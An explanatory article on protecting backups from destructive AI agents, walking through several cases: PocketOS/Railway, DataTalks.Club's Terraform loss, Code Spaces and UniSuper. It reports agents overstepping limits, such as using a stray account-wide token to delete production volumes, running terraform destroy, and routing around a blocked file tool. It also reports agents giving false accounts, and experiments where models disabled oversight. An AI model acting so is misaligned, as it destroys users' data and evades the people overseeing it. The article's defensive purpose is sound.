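# Immutable and access-separated backups as protection against destructive AI agents

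## Backups, agents and what a deletion can reach

A backup is a separate copy of data, kept to restore an earlier state if the original is lost or damaged. Organisations have long made backups to guard against failed disks, fires and mistaken commands, and more recently against criminals who deliberately delete the backups. AI agents can also destroy data. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands or calling other software, often without a person approving each step. Several agents have deleted files or databases that nobody asked them to touch, and some have deleted the backups too. The two most important protections against this are immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete for a set period, and access-separated backups, which an agent cannot delete with the logins and permissions it uses for its work.

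On 5 November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, wrote on X that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had deleted some of his files the day before. He had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and gone to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) gives in Polish. In it, Claude said it had accidentally deleted the file with the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus, along with notes from a 2023 class, and that there was no way to restore them. Claude had also found one wrong reference in the lecture notes, involving pages 484 and 485 according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), but had not edited them.

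Baude got everything back through Dropbox, a service that stores files online and syncs them across a user's devices. Al Watan adds that Claude itself suggested looking there. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes his post as a public service announcement, which seems right, since he lost an afternoon at most.

Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the survival of the Dropbox copies to Dropbox's version history, which Cross describes as "well outside anything Claude could touch". That goes slightly beyond the known facts because, as Cross also notes, nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or through what interface it reached his files. Dropbox's documentation supports a narrower claim. When a user deletes a file, Dropbox moves it into a deleted state instead of erasing it immediately. The user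 can restore it for 30 days on the cheapest plans and for 180 or 365 days on the others. Erasing it sooner is a separate process in which the user logs in to Dropbox's website, opens the list of deleted files, chooses "Delete forever" and confirms. Dropbox says even its support staff cannot recover the file after that.

An agent that can only work on files in a laptop folder cannot take those steps, but one that also operates a web browser where the owner is already logged in to Dropbox quite possibly can. Baude got the files back because Claude's deletion only reached the first stage.

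### Where the power to delete comes from

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs some of that text as commands, feeds the results back to the model and repeats this until the task ends. The commands run with whatever permissions that program has, so how much an agent can delete depends far more on the credentials it can reach than on the model. A credential is anything a computer system accepts as proof of who is making a request, such as a password, a key file or a token (a long string of characters that a program sends in place of a password).

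- **The user's own login.** An agent that someone starts on a laptop normally runs as that person, so it can delete whatever that person can delete. The operating system applies the same checks to both.
- **Tokens on disk.** Developers leave tokens in configuration files and scripts so that programs can log in unattended. An agent reading through those files to fix a problem can find a token and use it, as reportedly happened at the software company PocketOS, where, in Cross's account, an agent troubleshooting a test environment came across an infrastructure token and deleted production data and backups.
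- **Cloud roles.** A role is a named set of permissions that a cloud provider's customer can attach to a person, a program or a server. An agent on a server with a role attached needs no password at all, because any program on that server can request temporary credentials. Administrators often make roles too broad, since working out the smallest sufficient set of permissions is tedious.
- **Deployment systems.** Many teams describe their servers and databases in text files and let a tool such as Terraform create, change or destroy the real ones to match. The tool needs permission to do all of that, and an agent that runs the tool has the same power.

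A developer named Grigorev temporarily lost his database through the last route earlier in 2026, in a case that Tom's Hardware also covered. Claude was running Terraform commands for him and deleted the database, which held 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. He no longer lets the agent run Terraform and carries out destructive actions himself.

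Cloud roles and deployment systems often give access to the control plane, the interface through which a customer creates, configures and deletes cloud resources. The data plane is the route for reading and writing the data inside those resources. A data-plane command can empty a table, but a single control-plane request can remove the whole database and, in some services, the stored copies attached to it. Backups have their own control plane, where an administrator sets the backup schedule and retention period, and where anyone with the right permission can delete the backups.

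### Copies that follow the original

People use the word "backup" for several things that behave very differently when somebody deletes the original.

A replica is a second live copy of a database that receives every change made to the first, usually within seconds, so that the service can carry on if the first machine fails. Suppose a hotel chain runs its bookings database in one city and a replica in another. At 14:00:00 an agent, meaning to clear out some test records, runs a command that deletes every row in the bookings table. The first database writes the change to its log and sends the log to the replica. At 14:00:01 the replica applies the same change, and both tables are empty. Nothing has malfunctioned. The replica exists to match the original, and a mistaken deletion looks exactly like a correct one in the log. Had a fire destroyed the first machine at 14:00, the chain would have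 lost about a second of bookings. Against the agent's command the replica saves nothing. (Some databases let an operator hold a replica an hour or so behind on purpose. That helps if somebody notices within the hour and stops it.)

A synchronised folder does the same for files, so a deletion on one device removes the file from the others. Baude's syllabus was rescued by a separate Dropbox function that keeps deleted files and earlier versions for a limited time. People who say "it's in Dropbox" often rely on this function without knowing how long their plan keeps those copies.

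A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. The storage system typically makes it by noting which blocks of data belong to that moment and preserving them when later changes come in, which is much faster than copying everything. IBM's *What are immutable backups?* notes that snapshots usually sit on the same storage system as the live data, so an attack on that system can destroy both. Grigorev's snapshots failed him in a related way, because anyone who could delete the database could also delete them.

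A backup in the strict sense is a self-contained copy in a system separate from production. Separation is a matter of degree, and even a full history of every version can be lost if it is stored with the files it protects. Cross describes a second case, from September 2026, which nobody has independently verified. A developer told an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to modify only a test copy of a project and leave the original alone. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. The apparent cause was a Windows directory junction, an entry that looks like an ordinary folder but leads somewhere else on the disk, which made the originals appear to be inside the copy. The project's history was recorded in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. Git normally keeps its local history in a hidden folder inside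 the project, and that folder was reportedly deleted too.

Security guidance distinguishes between these copies for this reason. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, has separate sections of controls for backups, replication and snapshots. It also lists damage to an organisation's data protection as a separate threat from damage to the data.

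### How much work is lost, and for how long

A backup system stores a series of recovery points, each of which holds the data as it stood at one moment. The retention period is how long the system keeps a recovery point before it may delete it. This period determines how far back a restoration can go, and the interval between recovery points determines how much recent work is lost in a restoration.

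Organisations usually set two recovery targets in advance. The recovery point objective, or RPO, is the most data they can tolerate losing in a disaster, and they normally express it as a length of time. The recovery time objective, or RTO, is the longest they can tolerate taking to restore normal operations.

If a company backs up its database every night at 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, the newest recovery point is 14 hours old and 14 hours of work are lost. That meets an RPO of 24 hours but not one of four. If backups start every *T* hours and each takes *d* hours to finish, the worst possible loss is *T* + *d* hours of work, because a deletion just before a backup finishes leaves only the previous one. Copying two terabytes back at 200 megabytes a second takes 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours, so a company with an RTO of two hours will miss it even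 with a perfect backup. Before the copying starts, somebody also has to work out what the agent did and which recovery point predates it.

These sums assume that the newest recovery point still exists, which is a fair assumption when a disk fails but a poor one when an agent deletes data. If the agent can delete recovery points, the loss runs back to the newest one it could *not* delete. For example, a firm might take hourly snapshots in its main cloud account and copy its data to a separate provider once a month. Its real RPO is about an hour if a disk fails, but about a month if an agent with administrator rights in the main account deletes the database and the snapshots. A single RPO figure in a planning document doesn't show this difference, and taking more frequent snapshots in the same account wouldn't reduce the loss from such an agent.

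### What ransomware taught

The methods for keeping a copy out of reach of a powerful account come mostly from defences against ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can read them without a key the attackers offer to sell. A typical attack on an organisation takes days or weeks. The attackers get in through a stolen password or an unpatched program, then move from machine to machine, collecting more powerful credentials until they have an administrator's. They wait until then to encrypt everything at once and demand payment.

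Ransomware attackers look for backups before they encrypt production data, because a victim who can restore the data has much less reason to pay for the key. IBM names LockBit, Qilin and Akira among the groups that routinely attack backup systems first. It also cites a market-research figure that 66% of US organisations have seen ransomware attempts on their backup repositories. The exact percentage deserves little weight, since IBM sells backup storage and is citing someone else's research, but the attackers' motive is reason enough to expect such attempts.

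Because of ransomware, defenders could no longer assume that whoever held administrator credentials was on the organisation's side, and they had to plan for an intruder with every permission. They added to the old 3-2-1 rule (three copies, on two kinds of storage, one of them elsewhere) by taking some copies offline, putting others under retention locks that prevent deletion until a set date, and moving control of the backups to accounts that production administrators could not use.

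Unlike a ransomware attacker, an agent has been given access and usually does not intend to destroy anything. But a storage service will carry out a valid deletion request made with a valid credential, whether it comes from an extortionist or from an agent that deletes data because of a misunderstanding. As with ransomware, the useful test of a set of backups is therefore which copies would survive if the agent used every permission it has or can obtain.

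The test does not depend on the agent's likely behavior or its instructions. Baude's request was about page numbers. The developer in the September case, if the account is accurate, explicitly told the agent to leave the originals alone. Cross sensibly concludes that withholding write access is a stronger guarantee than telling an agent what not to touch. The words "or can obtain" matter just as much, because a token in a forgotten file counts as a permission once an agent has read it.

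For someone in Baude's position, the files on the laptop fail the test, as do the synchronised copies on other devices. The deleted files that Dropbox keeps pass if the agent is confined to the folder, but may not if it can use a browser that is logged in to Dropbox. A USB disk in a drawer passes, but it holds only what was on the laptop when somebody last plugged it in.

### What no backup can undo

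Even a backup that passes the test restores only data, and agents do other kinds of damage. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes an AI model that mistook a real company for the fictional target of a practice security exercise, broke in and took several hundred rows of live customer data. Neither the company nor the laboratory running the exercise noticed for three months. The company may not have lost any records, and restoring its database would not have retrieved the copy the model took.

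Restoring a backup can't recall a sent message either. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. Restoring the sender's computer to the previous day would leave the tip with the police. The same is true of payments and orders to suppliers, where a restoration can also add confusion because it rewinds only one side's records. If the hotel chain restores last night's bookings, guests who booked this morning will still arrive, with confirmations that no longer match anything in its database.

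## How one command deletes data and its backups together

The agent that deleted Grigorev's database deleted its snapshots with the same command. Two months later, another agent deleted PocketOS's production database and the attached backups with one request to the hosting company Railway. Neither command named a backup. The cloud provider's software found what else belonged to the named resource and deleted that too, which engineers call cascading deletion.

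### Parents and children

A cloud provider keeps a record of everything a customer creates, and many records point to another record. A snapshot's record points to the disk it came from, so the disk is the snapshot's parent and the snapshot is its child. The disk's record may also point to a project.

Suppose the hotel chain keeps its bookings on a cloud disk called bookings-prod, with 30 nightly snapshots. An agent sends the provider a request to delete bookings-prod and attaches a token. A typical service handles it like this:

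1. The provider's server checks that the token is genuine and looks up whose it is.
2. It checks whether that identity may delete bookings-prod.
3. It searches for records that point to bookings-prod and finds the 30 snapshots.
4. It marks the disk and the snapshots as deleted. They disappear from the chain's dashboard, and nobody at the chain can open them any more.
5. Some time later, a background process frees the space they occupied so that other data can go there.

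If the service doesn't check permissions after step 2, an identity that isn't allowed to delete individual snapshots can still delete all 30 by deleting the disk. An administrator who reviews an agent's permissions and sees none for deleting backups may wrongly conclude that the backups are safe.

The data still exists between steps 4 and 5, for seconds in some services and days in others. The customer usually can't see it, but the provider's staff sometimes can, which is probably how Grigorev got his database back.

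Providers delete a disk's snapshots along with the disk partly so that customers who tear down test systems every day don't have to pay for thousands of leftover snapshots. Some snapshots also depend on the disk they came from. According to Railway's documentation page *Backups*, the company's backups are copy-on-write, meaning they share unchanged data with the original disk instead of duplicating it.

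### Which copies go with an Amazon database

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs databases for customers through its Relational Database Service (RDS). AWS calls each running database server an instance. RDS makes automated backups by regularly taking a snapshot of the whole instance and logging the changes in between, so a customer can restore the database to any moment in the retention period. Customers can also take snapshots by hand. AWS documents what happens to each kind of backup when an instance is deleted.

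The table follows AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world.

| Copy | What RDS does with it when somebody deletes the instance |
|---|---|
| Automated backups in the same region | Deletes them, unless the request includes an option to keep them |
| Automated backups replicated to another region | Keeps them |
| Snapshots taken by hand | Keeps them |
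| Final snapshot | Takes one just before deletion and keeps it, unless the request includes an option to skip it |
| Read replicas in the same region | Turns each one into an independent database |

The hotel chain's replica was no help against an emptied table, but a read replica in RDS does outlive the deletion of the whole server. (An agent that can delete one instance can usually delete the next one too, so this is luck more than protection.)

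Deleting an Amazon RDS database also deletes its automated backups immediately by default, according to *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's technical reference for the deletion request. Customers have been able to choose to keep these backups only since November 2018, when *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced the option as protection against accidental deletion. Manual and final snapshots are independent of the automated backups, as AWS's *Introduction to backups* confirms, and stay until somebody deletes them separately.

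A person who deletes an instance on the AWS website has to choose whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automated backups, then type "delete me" to confirm. A program can delete the instance with a one-line command, and AWS uses the defaults for any options the command omits.

A setting called deletion protection makes RDS reject the request. It is on by default for instances that customers create through the website, but an agent with broad permissions can turn it off with a single command that modifies the instance, without interrupting the database. Customers can also keep the automated backups when an instance is deleted, but a separate command, given in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, deletes those too. Deletion protection may well stop an agent that misunderstands its task, but not one that treats the rejection as an obstacle to get around.

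Broadcom's *Deleting RDS DB Instance fails with "NoDeleteAutomatedBackups must be specified"* describes an attempt to delete a database instance that was still linked to a recovery point in AWS Backup, a separate AWS service. AWS rejected the request because it would have deleted the automated backups too, and the error message included the option that keeps them. An agent that follows the error message deletes the database but keeps the automated backups.

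### The defaults that Terraform adds

Many teams never send these requests themselves. They run Terraform, which fills in the request from the settings in its text file. Where the file is silent, its own defaults apply. OpenFabr's *Resource*, an older copy of the documentation for Terraform's AWS plug-in, gives four that matter here:

- Terraform deletes automated backups along with the instance. This matches AWS's current default.
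- Deletion protection is off, whereas the AWS website turns it on.
- The retention period is zero days, so a database has no automated backups unless somebody asks for them.
- Terraform takes a final snapshot before deleting the instance, but only if the file supplies a name for it.

Of the four defaults, only the final snapshot protects anything. A configuration file must either name the snapshot or switch it off. Switching it off is less work, and the documentation's basic example does this.

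A developer might copy that example, add seven days of automated backups and change nothing else. If Terraform destroys the database, RDS takes no final snapshot and deletes all seven days of backups in that region. The developer can then recover the data only from a snapshot someone took by hand or from backups replicated elsewhere.

In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, proposed changing the company's deployment toolkit to keep automated backups by default when a database is deleted. The engineer called the existing default surprising and expected it to hurt people at the worst moment, when they thought they had backups and found they didn't. Keeping the backups would use some storage and wouldn't affect customers who have no automated backups.

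### PocketOS and Railway

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes founder Jeremy Crane as saying that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a virtual disk.

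The agent needed a token to do that. Crane wrote on X that it found one in a file unrelated to the task. He said he had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not realised it could also delete production volumes. The agent sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds and, by Crane's account, also removed all the volume-level backups.

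When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Newspapers quoted this reply widely, but it is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a model generates such an explanation after the event, in the same way it generates any other text. The command itself is not in dispute. Abdelwahab prints the same one in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

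The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. However often Railway had been backing up the volume, PocketOS could recover from this kind of accident only to a point three months earlier.

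Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. He argued that a single request should never be able to delete production data without confirmation, that tokens should be limited to the job they were made for, and that a copy on the same volume as the original isn't a backup. Railway's documentation supported him on the last point, since it listed as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

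In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment existed, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and Crane ended up with one that covered his whole account. So Crane was wrong that Railway had no scopes at all. His complaint is still partly right, because those scopes limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any that would limit an ordinary token to managing domains.

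The two accounts differ more on the backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. The deletion cascaded to Railway's records of PocketOS's backups, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway then recovered everything. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the engineers used, though his emphasis on the disaster backups suggests it was one of those.

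Both accounts can be true. Crane described what he could see. His dashboard showed no backups, and after 30 hours the support team still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. A customer in that position can't restore from a hidden backup, or know that it still exists, until someone at the provider finds it.

The reported recovery time also depends on when the count starts. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane gave the same figure. Computing puts the recovery at two days. PocketOS worked from the old copy in the meantime, so two days is the better figure for estimating how long another business would be disrupted. Crane's post had also drawn millions of views by the time Leib wrote about it, and most customers can't count on that much attention.

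Another Railway customer had asked for the same help eleven days before PocketOS and got a different answer. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) wrote in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used volumeDelete on the wrong one of a database's two conflicting volumes, and asked whether Railway had even a low-level copy of the disk. A Railway employee replied that the request deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window in the documentation covered only deletions made through the dashboard. If Railway does keep disaster backups for everyone, a copy of this database may also have existed, but nobody in the thread mentions one.

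The reply also shows that people at Railway knew about this behaviour. When a customer deleted something through the dashboard, Railway queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to undo it. Deletions made through the API, which an agent with a token would use, had no such delay.

Railway closed that gap within days. In *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026), Railway announced that volume deletions sent by programs now also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. This would have saved PocketOS a weekend, but it depends on somebody noticing in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

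Deleting a volume starts the 48-hour delay, but wiping it does not, according to the reply in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*, to a customer who lost a database on 7 May by replacing its volume. Months before PocketOS, a customer posting as tlonny had raised this worry in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, after realising that a mistake while clearing test volumes could also delete the production backups. As of December 2026, Railway still lists the loss of backups on wiping among its caveats.

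Railway now warns in its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* that only an offsite dump, a file of the database's contents that the customer exports, survives the deletion of a project or volume. The guide's instructions for automating dumps use a storage bucket in the same project, with storage outside Railway as an alternative. The alternative is the better choice for anyone worried about an account-wide token.

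### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written as alexeyondata, he describes how several reasonable steps led to the loss of the production database.

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Each time it runs, it compares the text description with the state file to work out what to create, change or destroy. The state file is its only record of what exists, so if the file is missing, Terraform treats every resource as not yet created. If the file describes the wrong system, Terraform makes its changes to that system.

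On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was setting up a second website with Claude Code. Claude had advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both under the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one.

Claude ran Terraform, which found no state file and began building everything from scratch. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked why, and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told Claude to use Amazon's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including the state file, from his previous computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.

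Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then reported that it couldn't finish deleting the duplicate resources one by one and would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

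The command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file. It would have removed the duplicates if Terraform had been using their state file, but the old one was in place, so it removed the production database, the private network around it, the servers and the load balancers that distribute traffic between them. The command is worded the same in both cases, so to tell the difference a person would have had to check which state file Terraform was using or read the list of resources it proposed to destroy.

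At about 11 pm Grigorev looked for the nightly snapshots in the console and found none. The event log listed an RDS backup made at 2 am that day, but clicking on the entry opened nothing. AWS support later told him that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots. He doesn't publish his Terraform settings, but the result is consistent with the defaults, which delete automated backups along with the instance. He mentions no manual snapshots, which would have survived the deletion.

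He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS had found a snapshot on its side that he couldn't see. Following a phone call and an internal escalation, the snapshot reappeared in his console about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether deleted data can be recovered. The technical reference for the deletion request describes the automated backups as unrecoverable, but the user guide for deleting an instance advises customers who have deleted one by mistake to contact support at once, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". AWS probably erases the data some time after it removes the customer's access, and the reference probably describes only what the customer can do. Contacting support within six days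 is therefore worthwhile, but the chance of recovery is too uncertain to rely on in a backup plan.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, some of them in Amazon's S3 storage service. He also restores a backup every night to check that it works. He is considering a separate AWS account for production. Until he has one, the new backups are safe from terraform destroy, but an agent with administrator access to the account could still delete them one at a time. He acknowledges that a command can also switch off the deletion protection.

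### Code Spaces and UniSuper

In June 2014, an attacker deleted both data and backups at Code Spaces without needing a cascading delete. Code Spaces hosted source code for other companies and ran on AWS. The attacker flooded its service with traffic, and staff discovered that the attacker also had access to the company's AWS console and had left messages there demanding money. Staff changed the passwords, but the attacker had already created spare logins and started deleting things after seeing the attempt to lock them out.

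By the time Code Spaces regained control, the intruder had deleted its disk snapshots, storage buckets, machine images and several machines. The company's closing notice said its offsite backups were also lost, so the intruder could evidently reach them, wherever they were stored. Some customers' code survived on machines that were still running, and the company offered to help export it, but it could not afford to continue and shut down.

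When deleting data also deletes its backups, moving the backups out of that cascade stops a single command from destroying everything. It gives little protection against someone with administrator access, who could delete the data and backups separately in an hour, and an agent could do so faster than a person. Code Spaces is still the clearest warning about keeping every copy under one login.

By contrast, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, still had backups after Google accidentally deleted the private cloud that ran many of its systems in May 2024. Members could not use its online services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. In the usual account, which Data Center Dynamics reported from an early joint statement by UniSuper and Google, the deletion took out both of the locations meant to protect the fund from an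 outage, and backups with a different provider saved it. People often cite this account as an argument for using two cloud companies.

Google Cloud gave a different account in its later report, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). Its staff had set up the private cloud in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one setting blank, which the tool filled with a one-year term. When the year ended, Google's systems automatically deleted the private cloud, which spanned two zones (separate sites within one region). UniSuper's other private clouds were unaffected.

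The backups UniSuper kept in the same region in Google Cloud Storage, Google's general storage service, also survived. Google credits those backups, along with third-party backup software, with making the rapid restoration possible. Google benefits from saying that its own storage helped, but UniSuper would have known if this were false, and the earlier statement doesn't contradict it. UniSuper may well have had copies with another provider too, but the common version is wrong that everything it kept with Google was lost.

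The backups survived because they were not children of the private cloud. The second zone was at a different site, but it was part of the private cloud and was deleted with it. To tell whether a copy would survive a cascade, a customer therefore has to check what it belongs to in the provider's records, because its distance from the original is not a reliable guide. With RDS, a copy in another region does survive, but only because Amazon wrote the rule that way.

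UniSuper also got no warning, because Google normally notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, and no customer had requested this one. Railway's 48-hour delay failed for a similar reason. It applied to deletions made through the dashboard, and the agent used another route. Such safeguards protect against every deletion only if the provider builds them into the step that deletes the data.

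UniSuper had made its surviving backups itself and knew where they were. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered in full only because their providers found copies that the customers did not control and had not known about. Neither customer could have tested those copies beforehand or restored them without the provider's staff.

| Case | What the deletion removed | Authority behind it | Which copy survived | Why it survived |
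|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Production volume; its backups vanished from view | An agent with an account-wide token it had found in a file | Railway's own copy, probably an offsite disaster backup; also a three-month-old copy that PocketOS could restore | Railway keeps disaster backups apart from customers' volumes |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Database, automated snapshots, servers and network | An agent running Terraform with the owner's access to AWS | A snapshot that only AWS support could see | AWS apparently had not yet erased it |
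| Code Spaces, 2014 | Snapshots, storage buckets, machine images, several machines and most backups | An intruder logged in to the company's AWS console | Some customers' code on live machines | The intruder had not deleted those machines |
| UniSuper, 2024 | One private cloud across two zones | Google's automation, after its staff left a setting blank | Backups in Google Cloud Storage in the same region | They did not belong to the private cloud |

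## The privileged agent as an insider

The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were each already working on their owner's systems and used credentials that those systems accepted, so neither broke in. Security researchers call a person in that position an insider, and they had worked out ways to limit what insiders can destroy long before anyone gave credentials to AI agents.

### Starting after the break-in

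A ransomware attack has five main steps, and defenders may catch the attackers at any of them. A privileged agent, one whose credentials let it change or delete production systems, starts at the third.

| Step | What can stop a ransomware crew | Does it stop a privileged agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | Email filters, software updates, a second login check | No, because the owner let the agent in |
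| Gain privileges | Narrow permissions for each account, alerts about odd logins | Only if the agent's permissions are narrow and it can't find a stronger credential |
| Explore | Alerts about accounts reading files they don't normally read | Weakly, because reading unfamiliar files is part of the agent's job |
| Destroy backups | Retention locks, separate backup accounts, offline copies | Yes |
| Encrypt or delete the data | Software that detects mass changes to files | Partly, because the alert may come after the deletion has finished |

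The agent's owner deliberately gives up the first defence, denying access, because an agent without access would be useless. The owner also has less time to notice an attack. Human attackers who explore a system for a week give defenders a week to detect them, whereas an agent can go from reading a configuration file to deleting a database within a minute.

Many ransomware campaigns now begin with a compromised user identity, according to Security Magazine, so those criminals, like a privileged agent, skip much of the work of breaking in. Defences around the backups were already important for that reason, and they are sometimes the only defences left against a privileged agent.

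### Insiders who mean no harm

Carnegie Mellon University (2022) defines insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. This covers an administrator who deletes the wrong server by mistake as well as one who deletes a server for revenge. The US government's definition, in NIST's glossary entry *insider threat*, similarly includes the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly".

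These definitions assume that the insider is a person, but otherwise they fit an AI agent easily. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to two conditions, authorised access and an action that does damage, and argues that AI models in government now meet both. Three of the paper's four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The paper adds that most official insider programmes cover only people. The guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA revised in September 2026 still treated only people as insiders. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), its new material on AI covers the use of AI to deceive employees, but not AI systems as insiders.

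### Mistakes, hijacking and unwanted aims

Security Magazine sorts insiders into negligent, compromised and malicious ones. Agents can cause damage in roughly the same three ways.

A mistaken agent tries to do what its owner wants but gets it wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On Linux and Mac computers, "~" is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the agent's command deleted the home directory instead.

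A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions, which reach it through text it reads or through a tampered tool. In another case from Zhong and colleagues, an agent took instructions from a web page and leaked secrets. If an agent has permission to delete data, an attacker who controls it could just as easily have it do that instead.

An agent may also pursue an aim that its owner would reject. Evidence for this comes mainly from experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite several in which models tried to disable the mechanism overseeing them, but caution that behaviour in such tests may not carry over to ordinary use. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club look like mistakes.

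*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) claims that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". The survey uses the term only for agents with unwanted aims that behave well in tests, so the claim is true by definition and doesn't show how often tests miss a bad model. It is still a fair reason not to let an agent delete backups just because it passed some tests.

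A backup design should protect the data in all three cases because the storage service receives the same valid request in each, as it does with ransomware. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to distinguish between malice, a simple mistake and a compromised account.

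Some protections work against only one cause of destructive actions. A confirmation prompt may stop an agent that has confused two databases, but not one following an attacker's instructions. A retention lock blocks deletion whatever the reason for it.

Mistaken agents can also keep trying after they are blocked. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports involving a gap between an agent's built-in file tools, which enforce the user's restrictions, and the command line, which often doesn't. In some of these reports, an agent that was blocked from deleting a file one way deleted it the other way. An agent could do this just to finish its task, without any bad motive.

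Hijacked agents and agents with their own aims may also look for the backups deliberately or wait for a better moment to act. An owner who has planned only for accidents could overlook this risk.

### What 290 reports show

Zhong and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of agents damaging files. They collected 290 public reports about 13 agent products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

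The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed damage, 49 as demonstrations of a working attack and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They based the percentages below on the 207 incidents and demonstrations, and each row excludes reports for which they didn't know the answer.

| What they recorded | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| Kind of damage | Overwriting and other writes 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
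| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, partial permanent loss 17%, total loss 23% |

Deletion therefore accounts for at most about 80 reports. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable, but that figure covers every kind of damage, not just deletion.

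These numbers don't measure how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. People are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they restored in ten seconds, so 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. The share of damage that users notice immediately is probably well below 83%, because users can't report damage they haven't noticed, and the reports of unnoticed harm came from security researchers.

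The figure for agents' reactions matters most for backups. If two-thirds of agents in these reports carried on as normal, an owner can't count on the agent to warn them before the last good copy is gone.

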